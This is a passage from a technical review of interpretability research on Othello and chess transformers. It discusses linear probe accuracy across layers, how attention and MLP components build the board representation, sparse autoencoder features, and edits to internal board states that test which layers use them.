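Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million training games available and Singh and colleagues had 50,000, and both reached 99.4% accuracy on relative labels after block 6. *How High Is 0.6?* used 1,000 games in total, with eight random positions from each, which left about 4,700 training positions per square. Its linear probe reached 98.6% at about the same depth, and it treats its accuracies as lower bounds because the training set was so small. The 0.8-point gap between its result and the other two is sixteen times the drop Cao and colleagues measured after block 8.

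Too little data can also change the shape of a profile. In ordinary linear regression with $p$ Gaussian inputs and $n$ independent examples, the expected squared error on new data is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error of the best possible linear predictor. With 512 inputs and 4,700 examples, estimation adds 12% to the error. With 100,000 examples it adds 0.5%. Board probes are classifiers, and positions from the same game are not independent, so the true numbers will differ. But the extra error is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so if later blocks make the board slightly harder to read, a small training set will exaggerate the decline.

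Activation size can also change the shape of the profile. As noted earlier, the residual-stream vector in GPT2-XL grows about eightfold over the network. If activations become $s$ times larger, a probe can make the same predictions with weights $1/s$ as large. Researchers often add a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to discourage large weights, and this penalty is then $s^2$ times smaller. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty is therefore 64 times smaller where activations are eight times larger. A $\lambda$ that is too large reduces accuracy most at the early sites and makes the profile rise too steeply, while one that is too small leaves the later sites less protected against overfitting than the early ones.

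A fixed learning rate can instead lower probe accuracy at the later sites. Optimizers like Adam change each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large the activations are. If the activations are eight times larger, each step moves the probe's scores about eight times as far, and the probe may keep overshooting the best solution. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and Karvonen used 0.001, both with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and a weight decay of 0.01. Each lists a single setting for all layers. Dividing the activations at each site by their typical size would remove most of this problem.

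Choosing the best layer from the test results can make readability appear to fall in later layers by chance. Suppose the last three sites are equally readable, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with standard error $s$. The highest measured accuracy will be about $0.85s$ above the last one on average. Using the same test games at every site makes the errors similar and shrinks this effect. *How High Is 0.6?* avoids it by choosing the layer on one set of games and measuring its accuracy on another.

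### What averages hide

Almost half of the squares in an Othello test set are empty, and these are easy to read. Scoring only the filled squares would make most changes in accuracy nearly twice as large.

The mix of early and late positions can matter more. Nanda and colleagues' probes become less accurate towards the end of the game, so a test set with more late positions gives lower accuracy. The mix can also move the peak if different blocks are best at different stages. Suppose accuracy after block 6 is 99.9% in the first half of the game and 98.9% in the second, and accuracy after block 8 is 99.7% and 99.1%. The two blocks tie at 99.4% when both halves count equally. Block 6 is ahead, at 99.57% to 99.50%, if two thirds of the test positions come from the first half, but block 8 is ahead, at 99.30% to 99.23%, if two thirds come from the second.

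Per-square accuracy is also a poor guide to how often the whole board is right. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks on 10 million human chess games to output the full position after every move. Each position has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for details such as castling rights and move counters. The networks output these labels directly, so their accuracy measures something different from a probe's, but in both cases a full position is correct only if every label is correct.

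On held-out human games, a transformer with one block got 95.8% of labels right but only 26.7% of positions completely right. It tracked only two games out of 10,000 without an error. If errors were independent, only about 4% of positions would be completely right, so the errors must cluster. Positions had 3.1 wrong labels on average, or 4.3 among those with at least one. On games of random legal moves, which are much longer, the same network got 85.4% of labels right and 2.6% of positions completely right.

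The two measures also give different impressions of improvement. Walker and Lyons' two-block transformer got 99.45% of labels right, a gain of less than 4 points over the one-block model, while the share of fully correct positions rose by 48 points to 74.4%. (The larger network is also wider, so depth alone may not explain the gain.)

When per-square accuracy falls from one layer to the next, the share of boards that the probe reads perfectly helps locate the new errors. That share stays the same if the errors fall on boards the probe already misread, and drops if they are spread over boards it previously read correctly. The second kind of decline matters more for reconstructing complete positions from the activations.

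### A protocol for testing a decline

A claim that the board becomes less readable in late layers would be much stronger if a study took these steps:

1. Replay each game to find whose turn it is, use relative labels, and choose the test positions before looking at any results. Fit a separate probe for whose turn it is.
2. Split the data by game into training, selection and test sets. Increase the number of training games until doubling it changes the accuracy at each site by much less than the claimed decline.
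3. Rescale the activations at every site, tune the penalty and learning rate for each site on the selection games, and train until the loss stops falling.
4. Fit the same probes to several untrained networks, and calculate a no-flip floor on the same test positions.
5. Choose the peak on the selection games. On the test games, measure the difference between that site and the last one, with an interval based on resampling whole games. Repeat the fit with different training games.
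6. Report accuracy on filled squares, accuracy at each stage of the game, and the share of boards with no errors.
7. Repeat the measurement on networks trained from different random weights before attributing the decline to training in general.

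## What attention and MLP layers each add to the board representation

A probe on the residual stream reads the sum of everything written to it so far, while a probe on one MLP layer's output reads only what that layer adds. The MLP probe can therefore do badly at a depth where the residual stream probe recovers the board almost perfectly, and a drop in the MLP probe's accuracy doesn't mean that the residual stream is losing the board state.

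### Splitting a readout into its parts

For one square, let $w$ be the "mine" row of a linear probe minus its "yours" row. The probe prefers "mine" when $w\cdot x$ is positive. (Only differences between rows matter, because adding the same vector to every row leaves the softmax unchanged.) Writing $\text{Attn}_j$ and $\text{MLP}_j$ for the outputs of block $j$, the score after block $k$ is

$$w\cdot x_k = w\cdot x_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(w\cdot \text{Attn}_j + w\cdot \text{MLP}_j\big)$$

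Each attention term splits further into eight heads and each MLP term into 2,048 neurons, so researchers can trace a linear readout back to the components that produced it. Nanda and colleagues give this as a main practical benefit of linear readouts.

Here is an invented example for a disc on D4 that is mine:

| | Attention adds | MLP adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | – | 0.1 |
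| Block 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Block 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Block 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Block 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Block 5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 3.5 |

Blocks 4 and 5 together add only 0.1, so a plot of each block's contribution would peak at block 3 and then drop to almost zero, even though the running total stays near its maximum.

Fitting a new probe to a component's output tests whether the board can be read from it, while multiplying that output by a fixed $w$ measures what the component adds along that direction. Suppose a late head erases the board by writing its negative. A new probe would read the board perfectly from that head's output, because it can learn to reverse the signs. The fixed direction would give a negative contribution, which correctly identifies the head as an eraser. But a fixed direction misses anything the component writes in other directions. This is a modest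 risk in Othello-GPT, since probes fitted at different depths point in similar directions.

### How the network finds empty squares

The first attention layer raises probe accuracy for empty squares from 76.8% to 98.9% by broadcasting each move to all later positions.

Nanda and colleagues first showed from the weights alone that attending to a move adds the information that its square is filled. They multiplied the move's embedding by the value and output matrices of a head in block 1, which gives the vector the head writes when it attends to that move. If this vector encodes that the square is filled, it should point away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square. Over the 60 playable squares, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the "empty" direction was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a similarity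 within 0.1 of zero.

They then checked the activations by taking 4,569 partial games containing a chosen move, such as A4, and replacing that move with another that kept the game legal. Comparing the two versions showed how much each head had contributed to the readout that A4 was filled. Different heads responded depending on which player had made the move.

A separate note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, follows individual squares through the same block. In one game, a player fills B3 on move 30. At every other position, the attention output is enough to tell whether B3 is empty. At position 30, most of the signal comes from the MLP layer, where neuron 1442 pushes the residual stream away from the "B3 is empty" direction. This neuron fires only when someone has just played on B3. The note reports one such neuron for each square filled in that game, and a check by eye of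 about 20 other games showed the same neurons responding to the same squares.

The embedding accounts for almost all of these neurons' activation. At position 31, head 3 (counting from 1) of the first attention layer copies the information about B3 from one move back, and at position 32, head 4 copies it from two moves back. Other heads attend to moves further back. The first attention layer therefore supplies information about earlier moves, while the first MLP layer marks the latest one.

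This may explain most of the errors that remain at 98.9% accuracy, which amount to about 0.7 squares per board. If the "empty" direction doesn't yet register the latest move before the MLP layer runs, the probe will get one square wrong on most boards. This is a guess, but counting errors on the latest square alone would settle it. According to the note, it is puzzling that the network uses neurons here, since the embedding could have pointed along the "empty" direction from the start. The note suggests that the network has spare capacity.

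### Heads that follow one player

Many heads attend only to every other move. In Othello-GPT's first attention layer, heads 1, 3 and 8 attend to moves an odd number of steps back, and heads 4 and 7 attend to moves an even number of steps back. Unless a player has passed, the odd steps are moves by the player about to move, and the even steps are moves by the opponent. The same two groups of heads appear in Nanda and colleagues' work and in the note on blank cells.

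These patterns suit relative labels ("mine" and "yours"), which swap at every position unless a move flips the disc. A head that mixed positions an even and an odd number of steps back would blend the two labels. A head that reads only even steps back can copy the labels unchanged, and one that reads only odd steps back can copy them with the sign reversed.

Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their own 8-block network into rough types. "Mine" heads follow the player about to move, and "yours" heads follow the opponent.

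| Share of heads by block (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 37.5 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 87.0 | 62.3 | 49.9 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| Yours | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 11.5 | 26.5 |
| Last one or two moves | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| First move of the game | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| Other | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

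Each head is 12.5% of a block, so percentages that aren't multiples of 12.5 suggest that some heads count partly towards several types. The figures are therefore rough, but the share of heads that follow one player falls sharply after block 6, from 87% in blocks 5 and 6 to about a quarter in blocks 7 and 8. A head that always attends to the first move copies from that move at every position, so it can't be tracking recent changes on the board.

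Early heads also spread their attention over the whole game, while later ones concentrate on the most recent moves. Hazineh and colleagues infer that the board representation is largely final from block 5 onwards, although their probe accuracy still improves in block 6. Attention patterns and probe accuracy change at about the same depth, which supports the idea that the plateau begins when the network has mostly finished building the board representation.

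### Neurons that update the board

Attention gives each position access to the earlier moves, but working out which discs a move flips also requires the previous board. The network has no direct way to replay the game move by move, because what block 6 computes at position 29, for example, is available at position 30 only from block 7 onwards. Nanda and colleagues note that a full replay would take as many blocks as the game has moves, up to 60. The network has eight, so it has to combine partial results.

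*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines one source of these partial results, neuron 421 in the MLP layer of block 2. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule depends only on the latest move and which squares are filled, both readable by the end of block 1.

The rule is often right. If A4 traps two or more discs in that line, B4, C4 and D4 all hold the opponent's discs after the move. If it traps only B4, then B4 and C4 do, and D4 may belong to either player. But if A4 traps discs only in another direction, B4 and C4 don't change, and other components must outweigh the neuron's contribution.

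The note suggests that the network builds the whole board by adding up many small rules of this kind, but does not test this wider claim. If the claim is right, it would help explain why probe accuracy rises gradually. Suppose each rule is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of nine rules is then right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 about 98%. Real rules depend on each other and carry different weights, so these figures only illustrate how unreliable rules can add up to an accurate board.

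Neurons that fire under the same condition can write different information into the residual stream. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best matched the condition "G2 has just flipped". Two of them write "G2 is yours", which updates the board representation, and the other two write something else related to G2. To identify a neuron that updates the board, researchers have to compare its output weights with the probe directions. To identify one that helps to choose a move, they have to compare those weights with the directions that the final output map reads.

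### Neurons that turn the board into moves

Once the board is linearly readable, an MLP neuron can test in one step for the shortest pattern that makes a move legal: an empty square, one opposing disc and one of the mover's own in a line. Let $e$, $y$ and $m$ equal 1 when A1 is empty, B2 is yours and C3 is mine, and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes

$$\text{GELU}\big(10(e+y+m)-25\big)$$

outputs about 5 when all three hold and almost 0 when any of them fails. Longer lines need more conditions, and a neuron can also respond to several patterns that make the same move legal.

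To find such neurons automatically, Singh and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each tree uses a sequence of at most four yes-or-no tests to reach a predicted activation. They trained the trees on 6,000 games and counted a neuron as rule-based if its tree explained more than 70% of the variance in its activation. In block 6, which they call layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons met this threshold. The trees worked better than sparse linear regression and an older method for learning rules, and they described neurons in blocks 6 and 7 best.

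They then tested whether these neurons do what their trees describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They then switched off the neurons for the first pattern. The probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 in positions where only the first pattern held and 0.031 in positions where only the second did.

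Singh and colleagues describe the effect as five to ten times stronger for the targeted pattern, but that depends on the measure. Excluding the squares around the centre, where results were weaker, the average fall in probability is only twice as large. The move keeps less than 1% of its original probability ten times as often, in 7.7% of cases against 0.76%. Even when its pattern is targeted, the move usually keeps at least 1% of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

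According to Singh and colleagues, blocks 1 to 5 mainly build the board and blocks 6 and 7 mainly turn it into legal moves. The boundary can't be sharp, because earlier work they cite found neurons for these patterns in block 5, and relative-label probes keep improving through blocks 6 and 7. They excluded the last MLP layer from one experiment because simple rules describe it poorly and it seems to clean up the output.

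This change in function could contribute to a late fall in board accuracy if the neurons that write moves also write along the board directions. They need not, since most of the stream's dimensions have no effect on the move scores. Splitting the board readout into its parts, as above, would show whether the outputs of blocks 7 and 8 cancel the earlier board signal or interfere with it.

### Game identity, read at every site

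Chawla and colleagues made a similar site-by-site measurement in the network they trained on Classic and NoMidFlip Othello. They read the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP layer in each block, and measured the margin between the probe's score for the correct game and its score for the other. Blocks 1 to 3 produce only about 19% of the margin present after block 4. The MLP layer of block 4 then increases the margin roughly fivefold, and the attention layer of block 5 adds the largest single increase.

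Since an MLP layer can't add information, the fivefold gain in block 4 must come from making existing information easier to read. The jump in block 5 may also reflect new information, because attention can collect evidence from earlier positions. Chawla and colleagues describe this attention layer as routing the signal into a form that later layers can use.

They also zeroed each component's output at the latest position and measured how far the margin after block 5 fell. It fell by 3.97 without the block-4 MLP layer, 1.58 without the block-5 attention layer and 1.16 without the block-5 MLP layer. The first figure includes the indirect effect of giving block 5 a weaker signal. Within the block-5 attention layer, removing head 5 alone lowered the margin by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head. That is a larger drop than from removing the whole layer, so some of the other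 heads presumably reduce the margin slightly.

The block-4 MLP layer gets its signal from the squares on which the two games disagree. For each square, Chawla and colleagues took the direction that separates its true contents from its contents under the other game's rules. The layer's output had an average projection of 2.16 on this direction where the boards differed and about zero where they agreed. The size of the projection had a correlation of 0.975 with how often the games disagree about a square.

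This result is hard to reconcile with the other measurement, in which probes for the probability of each game did no better than a moves-only baseline until after block 5. The two measures can differ because a probe can favour the correct game more strongly without giving more accurate probabilities. Still, the depth at which game identity "becomes readable" shifts by about a block depending on the measure.

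### Features found without labels

The methods so far start from a label that a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum $\hat x$ of learned directions, called features, and its training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

where $h$ holds the weights. The second term penalises large weights and leaves most of them at zero. Researchers then check whether any single feature matches a property of the board.

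Du and colleagues did this at every layer of their 8-block Othello networks. For stable discs, they counted how often a feature predicted stability on a square with an AUROC above 0.8. (AUROC is the chance that the feature is more active on a random position where the disc is stable than on one where it isn't, so 0.5 is guessing.) Adding up the counts for the 20 features that they list for each seed gives these totals:

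| Feature–square matches after block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 8 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Seed 2 | 19 | 33 | 32 | 44 | 26 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Matches peak at block 4 with both seeds, but blocks 2 to 4 account for 72% of the matches with the first seed and 55% with the second. Blocks 5 to 8 contain more than a third of the second seed's matches, although Du and colleagues write that these blocks do not appear to learn stability. These shares are approximate because the printed row totals contain a few errors.

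The label itself is also doubtful. Du and colleagues mark a disc as stable if it is in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or surrounded by eight stable discs. As they describe it, the rule depends only on which squares are filled, not on the colours of the discs. With a black disc on A1 and a white one on B1, B1 would be marked stable, although Black can flip it by playing C1.

The features with the strongest matches in block 1 seem to detect filled corners. One matches the top right corner with an AUROC of 0.88, and its scores for the next three squares down that edge fall from 0.84 to 0.81. Another shows a similar pattern starting from the bottom left corner.

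The disc-colour maps use SAEs trained from ten seeds. For each seed and layer, they include up to 50 of the best features with an AUROC above 0.7. The features in layer 1 mostly match corners and edges, while those in layers 2 and 4 also match squares near the centre. Using ten seeds makes this pattern more reliable than the stability counts. The maps show which squares the features favour, but because of the 50-feature cap, they can't show whether one layer has more colour features than another.

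The accuracy of their linear probes still increases with depth, which is possible because a probe can combine features that the SAE search scores one at a time. Suppose three late features each fire in a different third of the positions where D4 is mine, and in no other positions. Each has an AUROC of only 0.67, so none would pass either threshold, but a probe that adds them together would identify exactly the positions where D4 is mine.

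Late layers could plausibly store features that combine several squares. A neuron that fires when A1 is empty, B2 is yours and C3 is mine carries some information about all three squares, but its activation doesn't closely match the state of any one of them. Such features can also reduce the SAE's sparsity penalty, since a separate feature for every filled square would require dozens to be active at once.

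Fitting a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ at every layer would compare the layers more fairly. If that probe stayed accurate, the board would still be present, spread over several features. If it failed while a probe on the original vector $x$ succeeded, the SAE would have dropped information that is still in $x$.

### Shared structure among the probe directions

Linear probes treat the 64 squares as unrelated, with three separate directions for each. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions share a simpler structure in Othello-GPT. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each of the three possible contents and a linear map $M$ that turns the residual stream into a small matrix. The score for contents $c$ on square $s$ is

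$$r_s^\top M(x)\, f_c$$

This probe reaches 99% accuracy with 52 numbers in each square vector and two in each contents vector. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for ordinary linear probes. The matrix $M(x)$ contains 104 numbers, so the board fits into fewer than the 128 dimensions that 64 independent squares would need.

Lee and colleagues compared the tensor product probe with a compressed version of the ordinary probes. When they kept only the 80 most important dimensions of the ordinary probes' weights, which takes about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, accuracy fell to 85%. They needed 120 dimensions to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because it was trained for accuracy, while the compression preserved the weights as closely as possible. A linear probe trained from the start with 104 dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

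The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. Lee and colleagues looked up the vectors most similar to each square's, and about 60% belonged to neighbouring squares. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. For a control probe trained on random codes for real boards, they explained 24%, so part of the pattern comes from the game positions and the form of the probe. For a second control, trained on boards with randomly coloured squares, they explained only 3%.

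The main results come from layer 7 of 8, and probe accuracy at the other layers is weak evidence of whether the same structure exists there. If each square vector has 64 numbers, every square can have its own independent entry, so the tensor product probe is equivalent to the ordinary linear probes and should match their accuracy at every layer. Smaller square vectors give a more informative test, but the geometric analysis would also have to be repeated at each layer to show whether the board layout emerges early or fades late. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores the board in this form.

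If neighbouring squares share directions, a late layer's write that makes D4 harder to read may also make C4 and D5 harder to read. New probe errors after the last block would then tend to fall on adjacent squares, even when no move connects them. Researchers could test this with existing probes by comparing where errors fall after blocks 7 and 8.

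## Interventions: which layers use the board state

Editing a network's internal board state affects its moves most at layers somewhat earlier than those where probes are most accurate. In an 8-block Othello network, single-layer edits work in the middle layers but have no visible effect in the last two, although probe accuracy is close to its peak there. In a 12-block chess model, edits work best after blocks 3 to 7, and probes after blocks 7 and 8.

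### How to edit a board

A linear probe supplies a direction for each possible content of each square. Nanda and colleagues edit the board by adding one of these directions to the residual stream:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the direction for a feature such as "D4 is mine", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. The move list stays the same, so if the predicted moves change to fit the new board, the network must compute them at least partly from what the edit changed.

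The score for an edit is based on the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board. It is the number of illegal moves in that list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Because the list has as many places as there are legal moves, each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, and the score counts every mistake twice. If the altered board has eight legal moves and the top eight contain seven of them, the score is 2.

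| Edit to Othello-GPT | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Same experiment after move 30 | 1.988 | 0.112 |
| Subtract the "flipped" direction for a disc that just flipped | 1.686 | 0.486 |

The first two rows each average over 1,000 test positions, so a score of 0.10 means 100 wrong moves in total, and the network's list was perfect in at least 900 positions. The older method of Li and colleagues adjusts the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe reads the new board. It does about as well, with 0.12 errors per position for changed discs and 0.11 for erased ones.

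The last row shows the effect of intervening on the record of which discs have just flipped. Removing that record for one disc eliminates 71% of the errors, while changing the disc's owner directly eliminates 96%. The network therefore uses the flip record to choose moves, even though probes read it less well in the last two blocks.

These edits change the residual stream at every layer, so they show that the network uses the board state but not which layers use it. Nanda and colleagues also edited different ranges of layers and found that the predictions change only if the edit covers enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the network may compensate for the edit. Other researchers have seen this kind of self-repair in language models and call it the Hydra effect.

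The total size of the edit could also matter. Probe directions at different depths are similar, so adding $\alpha p_d$ at eight layers moves the final vector by nearly $8\alpha$ along that direction, while adding it at two moves it by only about $2\alpha$. Unless $\alpha$ is larger for fewer layers, both the number of layers and the total strength of the edit change in the comparison. Chawla and colleagues, who also edited all eight layers at once, warn that this may make the edit too strong.

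Editing a model's internal board also changes its moves in chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen identified the piece a model was about to move and deleted it from the model's internal board. For a pawn on C2, for example, he subtracted the probe's "my pawn" direction for that square. He edited 5,000 positions this way and sampled five moves from each. The share of moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 41.0% to 90.4% in the 8-block model and from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-block model.

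The edits also raised the models' illegal move rate from at most 0.2%, measured on the real board, to between 8% and 10%, measured on the board the edits were meant to represent. In one example, deleting the C2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

Karvonen steered playing strength in a similar way, by adding the difference between the average activations in strong and weak players' games. In games that started with 20 random moves, this raised the 8-block model's win rate against Stockfish from 15.7% to 31.3%, and the 16-block model's from 16.7% to 43.2%. These results show that the models use their estimate of skill, but include no comparison between layers.

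### Editing one layer at a time

Hazineh and colleagues edited a single layer of their own 8-block Othello network. They trained an inverse of the probe, which turns a chosen board back into an activation vector, and used it to replace the board encoded at that layer.

For each test, they took a game and two possible next moves. They played the second move, then edited the activations to match the board that the first move would have produced. If later layers used the edited board, the network's scores for the following move should resemble those it gives when the first move is played. They measured this resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same pattern, and compared it with the similarity without an edit. The two games share all their earlier moves, so the activations differ only at the final move.

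Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, they did not seem to affect the next move. Hazineh and colleagues call this surprising, given that probes on those layers classify 99.5% of squares correctly. They suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in its middle layers and chooses moves mostly from those layers' output.

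Smaller networks show that a board can be largely readable even when no later layer uses it. In a network with only one block, a probe reads the board about as well as it does after the first block of a deeper network, but editing that board does not control the next move. Only the output map comes after the edit, so no attention or MLP layer remains to compute moves from the edited board. In a 4-block network with one attention head per block, edits gave results similar to those in the 8-block network.

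### Reading and editing a 12-block chess model

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-block chess model on 94 million Lichess games played by people and bots. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each move usually takes two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination. They fitted separate probes for each stage of a move, so the player to move is the same throughout each probe's data and labelling pieces by absolute colour causes no difficulty.

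Their score is the legal move probability mass, the total probability that the model gives to tokens that fit a legal move on board $B$:

$$P(y\mid B)=\sum_{v\in G_B} y_v$$

Here $G_B$ is the set of such tokens and $y_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Suppose the model assigns 60% probability to moving a bishop and 40% to other legal moves. If the researchers delete the bishop and the model's probabilities don't change, the score on the new board is 0.40. If the model instead puts all its probability on moves that are legal on the new board, the score is 1.

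Like Karvonen, they deleted the piece the model was most likely to move. Across 498,058 tests, the average score on the altered board was 0.888 with the edit and 0.41 without it. The edit's direction matters far more than its size. Edits of the same length in random directions left the model's top move unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for edits along the probe direction.

The edit can also change several squares at once. After White plays a pawn to e4 and Black plays one to d5, the model gives a 75.8% probability to capturing the d5 pawn. Davis and colleagues removed the black pawns on d5 and e7 from the model's internal board and added black pawns on d7 and e5, which leaves the e4 pawn with no legal move. The model then gave a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the e4 pawn.

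The preprint compares edits at different depths. The table sets Davis and colleagues' description of the results beside probe accuracy after each block.

| After block | Probe accuracy (%) | Effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 78 | very little |
| 1 | 82 | very little |
| 2 | 85 | beginning to show |
| 3 | 90 | strong |
| 4 | 92 | strong |
| 5 | 93 | strong |
| 6 | 95 | strong |
| 7 | 95 | strong |
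| 8 | 95 | weaker |
| 9 | 94 | weaker |
| 10 | 93 | weaker |
| 11 | 93 | weaker |
| 12 | 94 | weaker |

The average F1 score peaks after blocks 7 and 8. The two curves overlap at block 7, so the gap is narrower than in the Othello network. But edits already have a strong effect after block 3, where probes misclassify one square in ten. They have lost some of that effect after block 8, even though probes there misclassify only one square in twenty. Davis and colleagues explain that early edits fail because the model has not yet encoded the board, and that late edits fail because the model has already used the board state.

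The pooled scores can't be a simple average of these single-layer results. In the pooled results, the model's first choice stayed the same only 0.05% of the time, and it would have done so much more often if edits at the embedding and after block 1 made up a fair share of the tests. The pooled scores may come from edits at several layers at once.

The late decline may also come from how the pushes are scaled. Davis and colleagues make each push half as long as the residual stream after normalisation. Normalisation gives every vector a length of about $\sqrt{768}\approx28$, apart from the layer's learned scaling, so the push is about 14 units long at every depth. But they add it to the stream before normalisation, and the stream usually grows from block to block. If it grew eightfold, as in GPT2-XL, the push would be only an eighth as large relative to the stream at the end as at the start.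 Late edits would then be weaker even if later blocks used the board just as much.

Earlier work on a 12-block model of the same kind shows how sensitive edits are to their strength. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, varied the strength $\eta$, the length of the push divided by the length of the normalised stream, from 0 to 2 over the first 25 moves of 500 games. The best value at move $x$ was close to

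$$0.3+0.7e^{-x}$$

which is 0.56 at move 1 and 0.33 at move 3. After the first move, a strength of 0.3 gave a success rate of 92%, but strengths outside a narrow range worked much less well. The later study used 0.5 throughout. Tuning the strength separately at each layer would show whether the decline after block 7 comes from the model or from the size of the push.

The probes' training data may also affect the curve. Davis and colleagues trained the probes on the last five tokens of each game but edited positions within the first 35 tokens, roughly the first nine moves by each side. Directions learned from final positions may work less well on openings, and the mismatch could vary by layer. The layer-by-layer results appear in the preprint but not in the journal version published about five weeks later, so they have less support than the pooled results.

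A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well edits based on it will work, even with the amount of data held fixed. Davis and colleagues also built probes from the features of sparse autoencoders. These reached up to 88% accuracy, close to the 90% that ordinary probes reach after block 3, where edits are effective. Yet edits based on the autoencoder probes hardly raised the score above 0.41, the model's score with no edit.

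The last vectors still depend on the board, so a loss of that dependence doesn't explain why late edits fail. Davis and colleagues compared activations for different move orders that lead to the same position. The average cosine similarity of these activations exceeded that of unrelated ones by 0.24 after block 1, 0.58 after block 8 and 0.70 after block 12. The final vectors therefore depend more on the position and less on how the game reached it than the early ones do. Two games with the same position also have nearly the same best moves, so the similarity could come from move predictions the model has already computed from the board.

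### What a failed edit can show

After the last block, an edit to the residual stream can change the output only through the final output map, and most of the stream's dimensions have almost no effect on the move scores. If a board direction lies within those dimensions, editing the stream along it cannot change which moves rank highest, even if a probe can accurately read the board state from it.

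An edit made with only one or two blocks left can fail even though those blocks still use the board. Suppose D3 is a legal move because D4 is yours and D5 is mine, and that neurons in blocks 6, 7 and 8 detect this pattern and add 2, 3 and 1 points to D3's score. Changing D4 to "mine" after block 5 removes all 6 points. The same edit after block 7 removes only the last point, and the remaining 5 may keep D3 among the top moves. A failed late edit is therefore good evidence that little of the remaining computation depends on the board, but it doesn't show that none of it does.

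Early edits can fail because later blocks restore the information that was removed. If a researcher erases the information that A4 is occupied from the activations at move 20 after block 1, attention heads in block 2 can still attend to the earlier position where someone played A4 and restore it. The edit then has little effect on the output, even though the later blocks depend heavily on the rebuilt board state.

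Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's point about paths through a network, described earlier, helps explain why one edit is rarely enough. After an edit at a single position, information about the old board can still travel through other tokens' vectors. Editing every position at one layer would block these paths, but it could not undo move scores that earlier blocks have already computed from the old board.

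An edit to the board state can fail because later blocks rebuild the original board or because the moves are already largely settled. Editing ranges of layers would separate these two causes. Repeating the edit at every block from $k$ onward prevents the network from rebuilding the original board, so the value of $k$ at which the edit stops working shows where the moves are largely settled. Editing only blocks 1 through $k$ shows how late the network can still recover the original board. Both tests would need to keep the total size of the edit the same for every range.

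### Switching between two games

Chawla and colleagues instead edited information about which of two games their mixed networks were playing. In the network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip, they took move lists that are legal in both games and added a direction pointing from Classic to NoMidFlip. The edit clearly increased moves that fit NoMidFlip at layer 5, but had little effect at layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8. Probes estimate the odds of each game with about 90% accuracy at layers 5 to 8, so this information, too, stays readable in later layers where editing it has little effect.

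The layer-5 edit changed the moves but left the readable NoMidFlip board almost unchanged, even on the squares where the two games' boards differ. This is consistent with a network that holds both boards and uses a separate signal to set the weight of each.

They then steered the components that build this signal: the block 4 MLP, the block 5 MLP and one attention head in block 5. They measured how the model split probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Classic's share rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered towards Classic and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering the second most important head in block 5 had no effect. Removing the components lowered the total probability of legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

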